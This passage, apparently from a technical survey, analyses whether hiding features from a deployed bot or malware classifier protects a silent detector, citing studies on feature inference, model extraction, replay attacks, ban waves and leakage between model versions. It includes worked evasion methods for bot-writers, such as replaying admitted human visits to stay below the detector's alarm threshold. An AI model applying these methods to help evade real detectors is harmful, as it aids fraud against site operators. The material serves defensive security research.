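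Later work has mostly clarified what each method assumes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the observational and interventional versions agree only if the features are independent, and conclude that no method of assigning credit is free of assumptions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a drawback of the interventional version, which often tests the model on combinations of values that could never occur. Martin and Haufe propose a third version that uses knowledge of what causes what. This version gives breakfast no credit, which is right for a doctor asking whether breakfast is a sign of diabetes but wrong for someone trying to improve the test.

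### Estimating accuracy without labels

To turn a ranking into actual amounts of relevance, an attacker has to know how often the classifier is wrong. The attacker can learn this from unlabelled data if the features form three groups that are conditionally independent of one another.

The bot-writer could use one yes-or-no predictor from each group, for example the classifier's answer for the exposed features, the pause before the click, and whether the visitor scrolled first. Three predictors have eight possible combinations of values. The shares of these combinations in the logs add up to one, so only seven are independent. The unknowns are the share of humans and each predictor's true and false positive rates, which also makes seven. With two predictors, there are only three independent shares for five unknowns.

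Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give formulas for this calculation, which they apply to AI models that judge the work of other AI models. Let $\pi$ be the share of humans and $g_j$ the gap between predictor $j$'s true and false positive rates. Let $c_{jk}$ be the covariance of predictors $j$ and $k$, and $T$ the average product of all three predictors' deviations from their means. Then

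$$c_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)\,g_j g_k, \qquad T = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,g_1 g_2 g_3.$$

Squaring $T$ and dividing by the three covariances makes the gaps cancel:

$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{1}{\pi(1-\pi)} - 4.$$

Suppose the logs give covariances of 0.068 for classifier and pause, 0.0544 for classifier and scrolling, and 0.032 for pause and scrolling, with $T$ = 0.01632. The ratio is 2.25, so $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 1/6.25, or 0.16, and humans make up either 20% or 80% of visitors. If all three predictors are better than chance, the positive $T$ means 20%. The classifier's gap is then

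$$g_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.068 \times 0.0544}{0.16 \times 0.032}} = 0.85.$$

Unlike the earlier calculation from covariances alone, this one doesn't require the bot-writer to know how common humans are. The bot-writer can use the gaps and $\pi$ to work out each predictor's error rates, undo the shrinkage from proxy labels, and calculate how much the pause would add to the classifier's answer.

As before, the data fit equally well if humans and bots are swapped. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that for three yes-or-no classifiers with independent errors, this reversed solution is the only alternative to the true one. An attacker can rule it out by assuming that the deployed classifier is more likely to admit a human than a bot. Steinhardt and Liang extend the approach to more than two classes and to predictors that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

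With only two groups, conditional independence isn't enough to recover how much scrolling adds to the classifier's accuracy. Suppose half of all visitors are human, half are admitted by the classifier, and half scroll. Of those admitted, 67.5% scroll, compared with 32.5% of those rejected. The classifier could be 85% accurate and scrolling 75% accurate, in which case scrolling adds nothing. If the two accuracies are swapped, scrolling adds ten percentage points. Both cases satisfy conditional independence and produce the same logs and answers.

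Steinhardt and Liang note that two groups probably still allow an upper bound on the error. Two groups may also be enough to learn the best rule for the hidden features. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that when labels contain random errors at unknown rates, the data determine the best rule only if there are two equally common classes. In the scrolling example, the best rule under either explanation is to treat scrollers as human, so the attacker knows to fake scrolling without knowing how much it matters. The co-training theorem avoids the need for equally common classes by assuming that the hidden features determine the class perfectly.

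Three groups of features help only if they are independent within each class. Bots built with the same toolkit might pause and scroll in similar ways, which would make those features look more accurate than they are. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence within each toolkit can be enough if every group of features carries enough information to tell the toolkits apart. If the dependence could take any form, an attacker can find only a range of possible values. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains this for language models, which may make the same mistakes because they share training data.

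With three predictors, finding the seven unknowns takes all seven numbers, so almost nothing is left to test the assumption. A fourth predictor would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and an attacker could check whether different sets of three predictors give the same answer. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the errors are uncorrelated if all four sets agree.

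A small random sample of true labels is a safer check. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, increasing the dependence between three judges raised the average error of the label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When people labelled a random 10% of cases, the error stayed at or below one percentage point.

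## What attackers know in practice, and what ignorance costs them

The case against held-back features assumes that an attacker can list the features a site records and obtain natural inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic assumed their attacker had the list but not the inputs. Other researchers have since gathered some evidence on how easily attackers can get either, and how much worse they do without them.

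### Knowing a feature and being able to change it

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe attackers on four scales, whose initials give the model its name:

- **Features:** which of the model's features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the way the model learns.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
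- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

The earlier list covers only what an attacker may know, but knowing about a feature is different from being able to change it. A bot-writer may know that a site checks the age of an account but be unable to make an account older. A bot-writer can also set features without knowing about them, because replaying a recorded visit sets every feature in it.

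Suciu and colleagues observe that security companies tend to keep their features secret rather than their algorithms. They describe a commercial malware detector whose architecture is public. It combines known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. This secrecy is stronger than what Predict-Detect offers, because a program's author doesn't submit its reputation score the way visitors submit their own click timing.

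### Attackers who know only some of the features

To measure what missing features cost, Suciu and colleagues simulated attackers who couldn't probe the defender's model. Each attacker trained a copy from whatever they knew, prepared an attack on the copy, and then tried it on the original. There were three targets:

- A network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker alters pixels to make it misread an image, and doesn't know about a frame of three or six pixels around the edge.
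- An Android malware detector with 545,333 features. The attacker slips harmless-looking apps into its training data so that, after retraining, it accepts one particular malicious app.
- A network that recognises everyday objects. The attacker again tampers with the training data, and again doesn't know about the edges of the images.

The table shows how often the attacks worked on the defender's model.

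| What the attacker lacks | Misread digits | Malware detector | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 34–40% of the features | 7% | 12% | 71% |
| 61–80% of the features | 3% | 3% | 63% |
| The exact design or learning method | 10–20% | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Some or all of the training examples | 18–19% | 21–29% | 62–69% |

Missing pixels account for only part of the fall from 80% to 7% on the digits. The attacker in the top row worked on the defender's own network, while everyone else had to train a copy, and even attackers who knew every pixel succeeded at most 20% of the time with a copy. On the malware detector, part of the loss also comes from using a copy, but missing features still did more damage than any other gap in the attacker's knowledge. Missing features made little difference on the everyday objects, probably because the edges of a picture contain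 little information about the object in it. How much a secret feature protects the defender therefore depends heavily on which feature it is.

The attackers also misjudged their chances. Those with missing features expected 67% to 86% of their attacks on the digits and the malware detector to work, judging by their own copies. An attacker who can probe a deployed classifier would soon notice such a mistake, but one facing a hidden detector wouldn't, because they can't see its output.

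Limiting which features attackers could change reduced their success less than limiting what they knew. Attackers who knew everything about the malware detector, but could change only the 40% of features that come from an app's manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components), succeeded 32% of the time, down from 50% without that restriction.

These results apply only partly to Predict-Detect. The missing features in these experiments affected the outputs of the model under attack, whereas Predict-Detect's hidden features affect only the silent detector. An attacker who can list every recorded feature also isn't missing any of them in this sense, but doesn't know which ones matter.

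### Finding out what a detector records

On the web, at least, attackers can identify most of the features a detector uses by watching what its scripts read. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a website, installed two commercial bot detectors, DataDome and BotD, and bought traffic from 20 services that sell "realistic" visitors. Neither company says which features its detector uses, but both detectors run scripts in the visitor's browser. The researchers loaded the site with a tool that logs what each script reads, which gave them a list of the browser properties each company collects.

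The list doesn't show which properties the companies' models use, because those models run on the companies' own servers. An attacker with the list is therefore very close to the one Sethi and Kantardzic assumed in 2018, who knows the features but not their importance. The list may also be incomplete, because a company can add information on its servers that no script in the browser would reveal, such as the past behaviour of an internet address.

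Customers of online prediction services have even less to find out, since they must know the features to send a query. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and Juels (2016) made near-perfect copies of several types of model and demonstrated their attacks on services run by BigML and Amazon. They point out that such services may accept queries with some features missing, which gives an attacker another way to test whether a feature is in use.

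In a test that closely resembles the proxy-label attack, Venugopalan and colleagues then trained a model to predict each detector's verdict from the properties of real requests, and ranked the properties by Shapley value. On requests it hadn't seen, the model predicted BotD's verdict correctly 97.7% of the time and DataDome's 81.7% of the time. But all the requests came from bots, so the ranking shows which properties distinguish the bots a detector catches from those it misses, not bots from humans.

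Of the 507,080 requests, 45% got past DataDome and 53% got past BotD. The share that passed DataDome ranged from 3% to 97% across the services. Nobody knows how much the sellers understood about the detectors, so these rates don't show how much knowing feature importance helps an attacker. They also date from late 2023 and don't describe today's bots or detectors.

### Getting natural inputs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe attackers ranging from those who know nothing about the training data to those with access to similar datasets from the same field. Even attackers without any real data can copy a model. Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026), in *TabKD*, copied models of tabular data using only made-up inputs, chosen to cover every pair of value ranges for every pair of features. Their copies agreed with the originals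 more closely than those of five rival methods in 14 of 16 tests, but such copies still don't help an attacker learn about hidden features.

Malware authors have plenty of natural inputs. The open Ember dataset describes a million Windows programs, half of them malicious, and labels which are which. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, used it to simulate an attacker who can't see inside the target:

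1. The attacker trains a neural network of their own on labelled programs.
2. An explanation method ranks the features by their effect on that network's verdict about one piece of malware.
3. From the top of the ranking, the attacker picks features that they can change without breaking the program.
4. The attacker tries different values for these features until the target classifies the program as harmless.

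The attack worked 37% of the time, compared with less than 25% for an earlier attack on the same classifier. It relies on feature importance carrying over from one model to another. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that importance carries over even if the models differ in design and training data, as long as their features are similar.

If they are right, a malware author could also learn the importance of features that a defender holds back, because the malware author's own network can use any feature in the dataset, whether or not the deployed classifier does. Such a malware author is like the attacker in the no-probe baseline, who has true labels and gains little from the defender's answers. The experiment doesn't test held-back features directly, though, because the attacker's network had the same 2,381 inputs as the target.

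These studies mention no comparable public collection for bot-writers, but bot-writers could build one. Venugopalan and colleagues bought half a million bot visits and collected 2,206 human ones by sending a link to students at their university. Anyone with a website could do the same, using a script that records the properties the detectors read. The students' visits would probably be enough to show that people and programs click differently, even though students may not behave like a bank's customers.

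### Facts about the data are hard to withhold

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, which could help an attacker copy the model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of the explanation help. It started from an existing attack in which the attacker takes a few real examples, asks the service to explain its answers, changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, and sends the modified examples as new queries. The attacker then trains a copy on all the answers.

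The explanations rank features by their influence on the answer. Only those from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input, also give the attacker useful values to try next. LIME groups each feature's values into ranges, and the useful values are the edges of these ranges (the "bin edges").

Across six datasets and five model families, feature-importance rankings gave no systematic help. Compared with changing randomly chosen features, following a Shapley ranking lowered the copy's agreement with the original by 0.16 percentage points on average, and following a LIME ranking lowered it by 0.64 points, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Individual results varied widely, from a loss of 15 points to a gain of nearly 10.

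The bin edges helped by 6.7 points on average, and by as much as 41 on a crop dataset. But by default LIME places them at the quartiles of the service's background data, the values that divide the data into four equal parts, and an attacker with similar data can calculate those too. In the 12 cases where the edges had clearly helped, attackers who calculated their own did as well as those who got them from the service. For one type of model on the crop data, attackers who calculated the edges from a single example of each crop gained 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for those who had the service's edges. Magara and colleagues then built an attack that doesn't use explanations. On data with continuous features, it beat the original attack by 16 points when the service withheld bin edges.

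One of their side experiments is closer to the bot-writer's problem. LIME can also choose its edges with small decision trees that use class labels. The simulated attackers had no labels, so they used the target's predictions on two examples per class as proxy labels. In the seven cases tested, their edges came within four points of the service's edges. The experiment covered only features that the target model uses.

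Withholding information protects facts about the model better than facts about the data. If a defender withholds a number that summarises a population, such as a measure of how human clicks differ from bot clicks, anyone with a sample of that population can still estimate it. To learn a classifier's weights, outsiders have to probe the classifier.

The experiments support that conclusion only up to a point. Quartiles are unusually easy to estimate because they involve one feature at a time and no labels, while importance requires both classes and often hundreds of examples. Every attacker also began with real examples from the right population, received probabilities instead of a bare accept or reject, and knew what type of model they were copying. Poorer data weakened them. When their examples covered only 6 of 17 crops or 4 of 10 digits, they scored 5.4 points higher on average with the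 service's edges than with their own. The rankings that proved useless covered only features in use, and were tested only as a guide to choosing queries. Knowing which hidden features matter could still be very useful to someone trying to fool a hidden detector.

### What a second feature is worth while it is secret

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, treat detection as a game. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour, receives the reward for it, and is penalised if caught. The defender chooses which patterns to flag, gains whatever the attacker loses, and is penalised for false alarms. Both sides know how normal users behave.

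In their main example, one user in five is an attacker. Each user has two chances to access a valuable server, and every access earns an attacker 1. Attackers also scan the network for other targets. An aggressive scan, which leaves many failed connections, earns 4.1, and a careful one earns 2. An attacker loses 1 if caught, and the defender loses 1 for a false alarm. Normal users take each chance to access the server 30% of the time, and 80% of them have few failed connections.

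The defender at first watches only the server and later also watches failed connections. The payoffs below are per attacker and were calculated from these parameters, not taken from the paper.

| What the defender watches | What the attacker does | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Server only | Knows this and plays accordingly | −5.46 |
| Server and failed connections | Is unaware of the second feature | −4.87 |
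| The same, with the same rule | Finds out and adapts | −5.51 |
| The same, with a new rule | Knows, and both sides have adapted | −5.17 |

There are four normal users for every attacker, so when the defender flags a pattern, it loses four times that pattern's share among normal users. With one feature, the defender does best by flagging everyone who accesses the server twice. This flags 9% of normal users, so the defender loses 0.36. The attacker then earns 5.1 whether it accesses the server twice and is caught or accesses it once and goes free. Several mixtures of the two are equally stable, and the table uses the one in which the attacker accesses the server twice 36% of the time.

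The second feature lets the defender flag aggressive scanners who access the server even once. While the attacker is unaware of this, the defender catches every attack and gains 0.59 compared with the first row. Once the attacker finds out, they access the server twice every time, since they will be caught anyway. Until the defender changes its rule, it is slightly worse off than if it had never added the feature, because it still raises the extra false alarms. After both have adapted, the defender gains 0.29 from the feature, all of it from flagging fewer normal users.

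Dritsoula and colleagues likewise found that the attacker's response greatly reduces the benefit. They advise that, before paying to collect a feature, defenders consider how easily attackers will learn about it, because the high returns may not last long enough to cover the cost.

Here the feature keeps half its value only because attackers would lose so much by faking it. A careful scan would reduce their reward by 2.1, while getting caught reduces it by only 1. If careful scans were as rewarding as aggressive ones, attackers could match the normal mix of the two, and the feature would be worth nothing once they knew about it. Click timing is probably easier to fake, because an attacker who knows how long people wait before clicking can make a bot wait that long.

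### When the attacker can guess the secret

Secrecy protects a classifier less if the attacker would have guessed what is hidden. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, about half of which had some defence against altered images. In these attacks, the attacker alters images to fool a model of their own and hopes that the images also fool the target. The study concerns secrecy about whether a defence exists, not secrecy about features.

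Attackers did better when their own model matched the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, attacks on defended models raised the error rate by 8.1 percentage points if the attacker's model was also defended, and by 2.5 points if it wasn't. But Fenaux and colleagues found that attackers who knew the defender's choice gained little over those who had to guess it, on average only 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on the larger ImageNet collection.

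The average error rates on CIFAR-10 suggest why. When the attacker used one model, defended models got 15% of images wrong and undefended ones got 77% wrong. When the attacker used the other, the rates were 20% and 25%. A sensible defender will therefore use a defence whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can assume this.

The same reasoning applies to part of what Predict-Detect conceals. Most bot-writers could guess that click timing matters, so hiding that fact protects little, but the distribution of human click times is much harder to guess.

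### Copying whole legitimate examples

A bot-writer who has recordings of human visits doesn't need to know which features are important. If a bot replays an entire visit, including its mouse movements, click timing and device details, any model that sees only those features must treat the bot as it would the person. This works even at the invented touchscreen site, where proxy labels fail, because a complete copy preserves the combination of pointer path and touchscreen.

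The bot-writer doesn't need to know which recorded visitors were human, either. The deployed classifier admits 110 of the 200 invented visitors from the start. If the bot-writer runs all 200 visits through the classifier and has the bots replay randomly chosen visits that it admitted, the hidden detector would accept 77% of the copies, because click timing looks human in 85 of the 110. It would accept only 20% of bots that had learned to fake mouse speed alone.

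The alarm would not go off either. It goes off when the rate of disagreement between the two models differs from the normal 25% by six points. Here the models disagree on 18 of every 100 humans and about 23 of every 100 copies, or 20.5% of all visitors, a difference of 4.5 points.

A bot-writer who replays only admitted visits by known humans would be easier to notice, because disagreement between the models would drop to a suspiciously low 14%. But retraining wouldn't help the defender, since this is the data nullification that holding features back was meant to prevent.

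The most basic limit on copying is that the copy must still do what the attacker wants, and a perfect copy of a harmless program would do no harm. Rosenberg and colleagues note that malware that relies on an imported function can't hide the import from a detector that looks for it. Bots that inflate advertising figures are less constrained, since they only have to load the page.

Dritsoula and colleagues give this limit a mathematical form. In equilibrium, if the defender flags a pattern $v$ sometimes but not always, the share of attackers who use it is

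$$\alpha(v) = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{fa}}}{c_{\text{d}}}\cdot P_N(v),$$

where $p$ is the share of attackers among users, $c_{\text{fa}}$ the cost of a false alarm, $c_{\text{d}}$ the cost of being caught, and $P_N(v)$ the share of normal users who show the pattern. If more attackers used it, the defender would always flag it, and if fewer did, never. Attackers therefore imitate normal users in proportion, but only on the patterns that pay best. They leave the rest of normal behaviour alone because it earns them too little.

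Attackers' limited control over features also limits what they can copy. A bot can replay a person's mouse movements but not the history of their internet address or the age of their account. Similarly, a malware author can't copy the reputation score of a popular program.

Copying only some of the features can expose a bot, because the copied features may contradict the rest. Among the bots that Venugopalan and colleagues recorded, those that claimed to be iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones have only 12. One service sold visits supposedly from Europe, and 99.8% of its IP addresses were consistent with a European location, but only 56% of its browsers had a matching time zone. Rules based on such contradictions cut the number of bots that got past DataDome by 48% and past BotD by 45%, while wrongly flagging about 3% of the students' requests. A complete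 copy of one real visit avoids these contradictions. A bot that combines one person's mouse movements with another's click timing avoids them only if the two features are independent among humans.

A bot-writer faces a further problem when making many visits. A person's device normally has the same processor from one visit to the next, but the busiest device in the study, which the researchers tracked with a cookie, reported many different types. Replaying one visit thousands of times leaves thousands of identical records, which a defender can find without knowing anything about clicks. The bot-writer therefore needs many recordings or has to vary the ones they have, and varying them convincingly takes some knowledge of how human click timing varies.

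## What the defender's own reactions give away

The proof that probing reveals nothing about hidden features assumes that those features never affect anything an attacker sees. But a defender has to choose which features to hide and has to respond when the hidden detector raises an alarm, and outsiders can learn from both the choice and the response.

### What the choice of hidden features reveals

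Predict-Detect ranks features by importance and alternately exposes and hides them, so the hidden features fall between the exposed ones in the ranking. Suppose a site records six features and exposes the first, third and fifth, which have importance scores of 100, 60 and 30. An attacker who knows these scores and the alternating rule can conclude that one hidden feature scores between 60 and 100, one between 30 and 60, and one below 30.

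The attacker still doesn't know which hidden feature has which score. Three features can be matched to three brackets in six ways, and the 13 hidden features of the mouse-movement data could be matched in about 6 billion ways. But at least two of the three hidden features in the example score 30 or more, so one picked at random is probably informative.

An attacker usually can't get the exposed scores from probing alone, because the F-values come from labelled data. Someone with labelled data on every feature could score the hidden ones directly, so the rule mostly helps attackers who can estimate the exposed scores another way, such as from the classifier's weights. Suppose the classifier is linear, the features are independent within each class, and their values follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes. The best weight for a feature is then proportional to $\Delta/\sigma^2$,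 where $\Delta$ is the distance between the class averages and $\sigma$ is the spread. In large samples, the F-value is proportional to $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$. If all features have the same spread, weights in the ratio 10 : 7.7 : 5.5 therefore correspond to scores of 100, 60 and 30.

A random split reveals less. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) covers systems that keep changing their configuration to confuse attackers, and warns that attackers can eventually learn the rule if the changes are deterministic. In their own experiment, Sethi and colleagues hid a random half of the features. This removes the brackets, but an attacker who knows the split is random can still expect the hidden features to be about as informative as the exposed ones. With six features, for example, only one of the 20 ways to hide half of them hides the three least informative.

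The defender could also compromise by tossing a coin for each neighbouring pair in the ranking. Both models would stay strong, and the brackets would widen to above 60, between 30 and 100, and below 60.

### When an ignored feature is a clue

Even an attacker who hasn't read about Predict-Detect can suspect that a defender is holding back a feature. Suppose experts agree that click timing helps distinguish bots from people, and a bot-writer finds that a site records it but the classifier ignores it. Either the experts are wrong or the site has a reason for leaving it out of the classifier.

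Some invented numbers show how strong this clue can be. The bot-writer starts out 95% sure that click timing is informative. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the site holds back half of its informative features and an 80% chance that it uses all of them. No site uses uninformative features.

| Well-known features found unused | Belief that the site holds features back | Belief that click timing is informative |
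|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 95% |
| Click timing | 72% | 66% |
| Click timing and one other | 96% | 87% |

The first discovery makes the bot-writer doubt the experts. The second makes it much more likely that the site is hiding things, which restores most of the bot-writer's confidence in click timing.

The clue is weaker if sites often leave out good features for innocent reasons, such as cost or overlap with other features. If ordinary sites leave out a quarter of their informative features, finding click timing unused raises the estimated probability of hiding only from 20% to 31%. A defender can also avoid giving this clue by hiding features that outsiders don't expect to matter.

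### Blocks, bans and alarms

In the published design, the hidden detector never blocks anything. A site whose detector is catching bots will be tempted to let it block them, but every such block depends on click timing, so an attacker can learn from it just as they learn from the deployed classifier's decisions.

The limit on how much information answers can carry applies here too. For a campaign of 10,000 inputs, it depends on how the defender reacts:

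| Defender's reaction | Possible outcomes | Most the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks or admits each input | $2^{10{,}000}$ | 10,000 bits |
| Retrains once, at any point in the campaign, or never | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |
| Decides at the end of the campaign whether to retrain | 2 | 1 bit |

The middle row is higher than the last because the timing of retraining also gives attackers information. An alarm after 200 inputs rather than 9,000 suggests that the attack looked much more abnormal to the hidden detector.

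One bit can settle a simple question. In the toy example where the classifier checks only $X_1$, probing can't show whether legitimate users send (1, 1) or (1, 0). If a campaign of (1, 0) leads the defender to retrain, legitimate users probably send (1, 1). To learn ten independent yes-or-no features at one bit per campaign, an attacker would need at least ten campaigns, and would face a new classifier after each retraining. If the detector reacted to every input, the minimum would be ten inputs.

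Sethi and Kantardzic write that the system handles attacks without users knowing. Outsiders can't see false alarms, because the defender retrains only if labels confirm a fall in accuracy. But a successful attack lowers accuracy, so the attacker will usually see the defender retrain. The experiments with five successive attacks depend on the attacker noticing this. After 10,000 attack samples, the simulated attacker realises from the accept-or-reject answers that the attack has stopped working, and starts probing the new classifier.

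Dritsoula and colleagues found that a second feature helps the defender most while attackers don't know about it. But using that feature to catch attackers also tends to end the secrecy, because attackers who start getting caught more often have good reason to wonder what has changed.

Game companies face the same problem with cheats. Blizzard, which makes the shooting game Overwatch, periodically bans tens of thousands of accounts at once using new detection criteria. The company says its detection updates are usually obvious only during these waves. Delaying the bans makes it harder for cheat developers to work out which change to their program led to them. EA also bans Apex Legends players in waves, but acts against individual accounts in between.

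A ban wave can still reveal more than one bit, because an attacker with 100 accounts can see which of them survived and so learn up to 100 bits. The limit falls to one bit only if the company treats all the accounts in a campaign alike at a fixed time. Waiting also lets more attacks through, about 5,000 for every 10,000 inputs if half the traffic consists of successful attacks.

Instead of waiting, the defender could block only a random share $b$ of the inputs that the hidden detector flags. If nothing else is visible, each input then reveals at most

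$$\log_2\!\left(1 + b\,(1-b)^{(1-b)/b}\right)$$

bits, however the attacker chooses inputs or repeats them. Blocking every flagged input gives the full one bit. Blocking half gives 0.32 bits and blocking a tenth gives 0.055, but at that rate nine in ten flagged inputs get through.

### Keeping the split or reshuffling it

After a confirmed attack, the defender can retrain both models on the features they already had, or rank the features again and deal out new sets. Sethi and Kantardzic tested both options, with these accuracies over the whole stream:

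| Stream | One attack, split kept | One attack, reshuffled | Five attacks, split kept | Five attacks, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 85.4% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 90.5% |
| Mouse movements | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Phishing pages | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Reshuffling gained an average of 2.4 percentage points with one attack and 1.7 with five. Most of the 2.4-point gain comes from the synthetic data. The gain with one attack averages half a point on the other three streams, and keeping the split did better on the mouse data. Reshuffling also avoided false alarms, as every stream with five attacks had exactly five alarms.

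Reshuffling can improve accuracy by moving more informative hidden features into the deployed classifier, but this also leaks information. Attackers have learned to imitate the exposed features, so these no longer separate the classes as well and tend to fall in the ranking. Suppose the three hidden features in the six-feature example now rank in the top three. Reshuffling puts the first and third of them into the deployed classifier. An attacker who compares the old and new classifiers can see that the defender has started using two features it used to ignore and probably considers them informative.

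Sethi and Kantardzic warn that reshuffling the features "transfers information about the hidden features onto the prediction forefront", where an attacker could collect it over several rounds. They found no record of such an attack, but advise defenders to keep the old split of features as long as it gives accurate models. Reshuffling makes more sense if each attack comes from someone new who knows nothing about earlier rounds.

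A defender who hides a new random half of the features in each deployment soon exposes nearly all of them. The chance that a given feature stays hidden through five deployments is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so on average only one or two of the 46 features in the phishing data would never have been exposed. Hiding a quarter of the features each time lowers the chance to 1 in 1,024. An attacker who hadn't probed every deployment would have seen fewer of the features.

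Moving target defences normally work because attackers' knowledge soon goes out of date. For example, a network address from last week may be useless today. But people don't move the mouse differently when a website reshuffles its classifier's features, so a bot-writer who has learned to imitate human mouse movements can keep using that knowledge.

Keeping the split avoids this problem only while the exposed features still separate the classes. In the toy example, an attacker who sends (1, 0) matches legitimate users on $X_1$. To recover, the defender has to add $X_2$ to the deployed classifier, where attackers can probe it. A hidden feature can help the defender detect many attacks, but only until the deployed classifier needs it.

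A smaller leak is possible even if the defender keeps the split. When labels are scarce, the defender gets more malicious examples by labelling inputs on which the two models disagree. The hidden features then influence which examples the new classifier learns from, and so may slightly affect its answers.

### Comparing successive versions

Outsiders can learn about changes in a model's training data by comparing the model before and after an update. Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019) showed in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* that the differences between two versions of a language model reveal detailed information about these changes. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) found in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* that two versions can reveal more about altered records than the updated version alone, especially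 if many records changed in the same way.

For example, suppose a site publishes the average click time of its first 1,000 visitors, 400 milliseconds, and later that of its first 1,100, 410 milliseconds. Anyone with both figures can work out that the last 100 visitors averaged 510 milliseconds, which they couldn't do from the second figure alone. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) proved that for a series of such averages of normally distributed data, the averages just before and after a known step contain all the information in the series about whether a particular record was added at that step.

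The number of model versions an attacker sees can matter more than how much detail the answers give. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, updated a small language model 80 times, adding and removing about 1% of its training sentences each time. Their attack used the model's confidence scores to work out when a given sentence was in the training data. It had an F-measure of 0.91, which fell only to 0.88 when the model returned labels alone. In a separate test, seeing half of the versions instead of all cut the F-measure from 0.90 to 0.73, and seeing a quarter cut it to 0.48.

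These studies tried to detect training records, not features. A newly used feature should be easier to detect than a single record because it can change the answers to many inputs, but none of the studies tested this. Their most effective defence, differential privacy, may not work for features. It adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one record, and Fu and colleagues used it to cut the F-measure to 0.36 or less. But it doesn't hide a pattern across the whole population, such as a difference between human and bot clicks, because the pattern shows up in thousands of records.

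A defender who reshuffles should therefore avoid leaving the old classifier available. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on recovering text that a model was meant to forget, notes that operators often keep several versions for rollback, auditing, debugging and staged deployment. If a site gives the new classifier to some visitors first, outsiders may be able to query both versions on the same day.

Replacing a model without new data has another weakness, which Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) address in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* for image classifiers that attackers have stolen outright. Versions trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so an attack built on the stolen ones often works on their replacement. Ding and colleagues add different irrelevant images to each version's training data, which gives the versions different weaknesses. This could make it harder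 to reuse an attack that exploits a classifier's quirks, but not one that imitates real human behaviour.

### Leaks from components around a model

A deployed model usually has other software around it, which can leak information even if the model doesn't. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, found such leaks at every stage:

- **Filtering training data.** Removing near-duplicates can make one person's record affect whether many others stay in the data. In one test, this made the privacy loss at least 7.5 on a scale where the formal guarantee promised no more than 1.
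- **Preprocessing.** A limit on input length let the researchers recover a language model's vocabulary, which included the usernames of people on Reddit.
- **Filtering outputs.** The coding assistant GitHub Copilot blocks text that matches its training data. From what it blocked, the researchers estimated that GitHub had last collected that data in October 2021.
- **Monitoring queries.** One defence rejects inputs that closely resemble earlier ones from any user. Its rejections showed with perfect accuracy which of 2,000 images other users had already sent.

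The query monitor is the closest to a hidden detector. Its designers meant it to stop attacks by rejecting inputs, but the rejections leaked information about other people's queries that the model's own answers didn't contain. They didn't leak the importance of features. A hidden detector would leak in the same way if it blocked inputs, triggered a puzzle or sent suspicious visitors to a slower page. The defender can reduce the risk by sending the deployed classifier's answer before the hidden detector runs.

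### Measuring the leak

Michel and colleagues describe an audit that a defender could adapt. The owner of a model tosses a coin to decide whether to plant a known record in one update, then runs a test on the released versions to guess whether the record was planted. Over many repetitions, the test's error rates give a lower bound on how much the system leaks. The bound depends strongly on which update the owner chooses, so it is worth trying several.

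To audit click timing, the defender could build two offline copies of the whole system. One uses the real data. In the other, the defender shuffles click timings among all visitors, so that they carry no information about who is human. The same simulated attacker, which has no natural inputs, then attacks both copies. In each run, the defender flips a coin to choose which copy's record to give to a test program. The record contains everything an outsider would see, including answers, blocks and retraining dates. The program uses it to predict whether click timing was informative in that copy.

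If the program is right with probability $p$, each run reveals on average at least

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about that question. At 75% correct, this is 0.19 bits. The defender can separate the sources of the leak by running the audit twice. With the same features hidden in both copies throughout, any difference must come from the alarms and what follows from them. If each copy ranks and splits its own features, the result also includes what the choice of split reveals.

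An audit with few runs can miss a small leak. In 100 runs, a program that guesses at random will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a score of 55 would not prove a leak. A better program might also find a leak that the one used in the audit missed, so the audit can show that a system leaks but not that it is safe.
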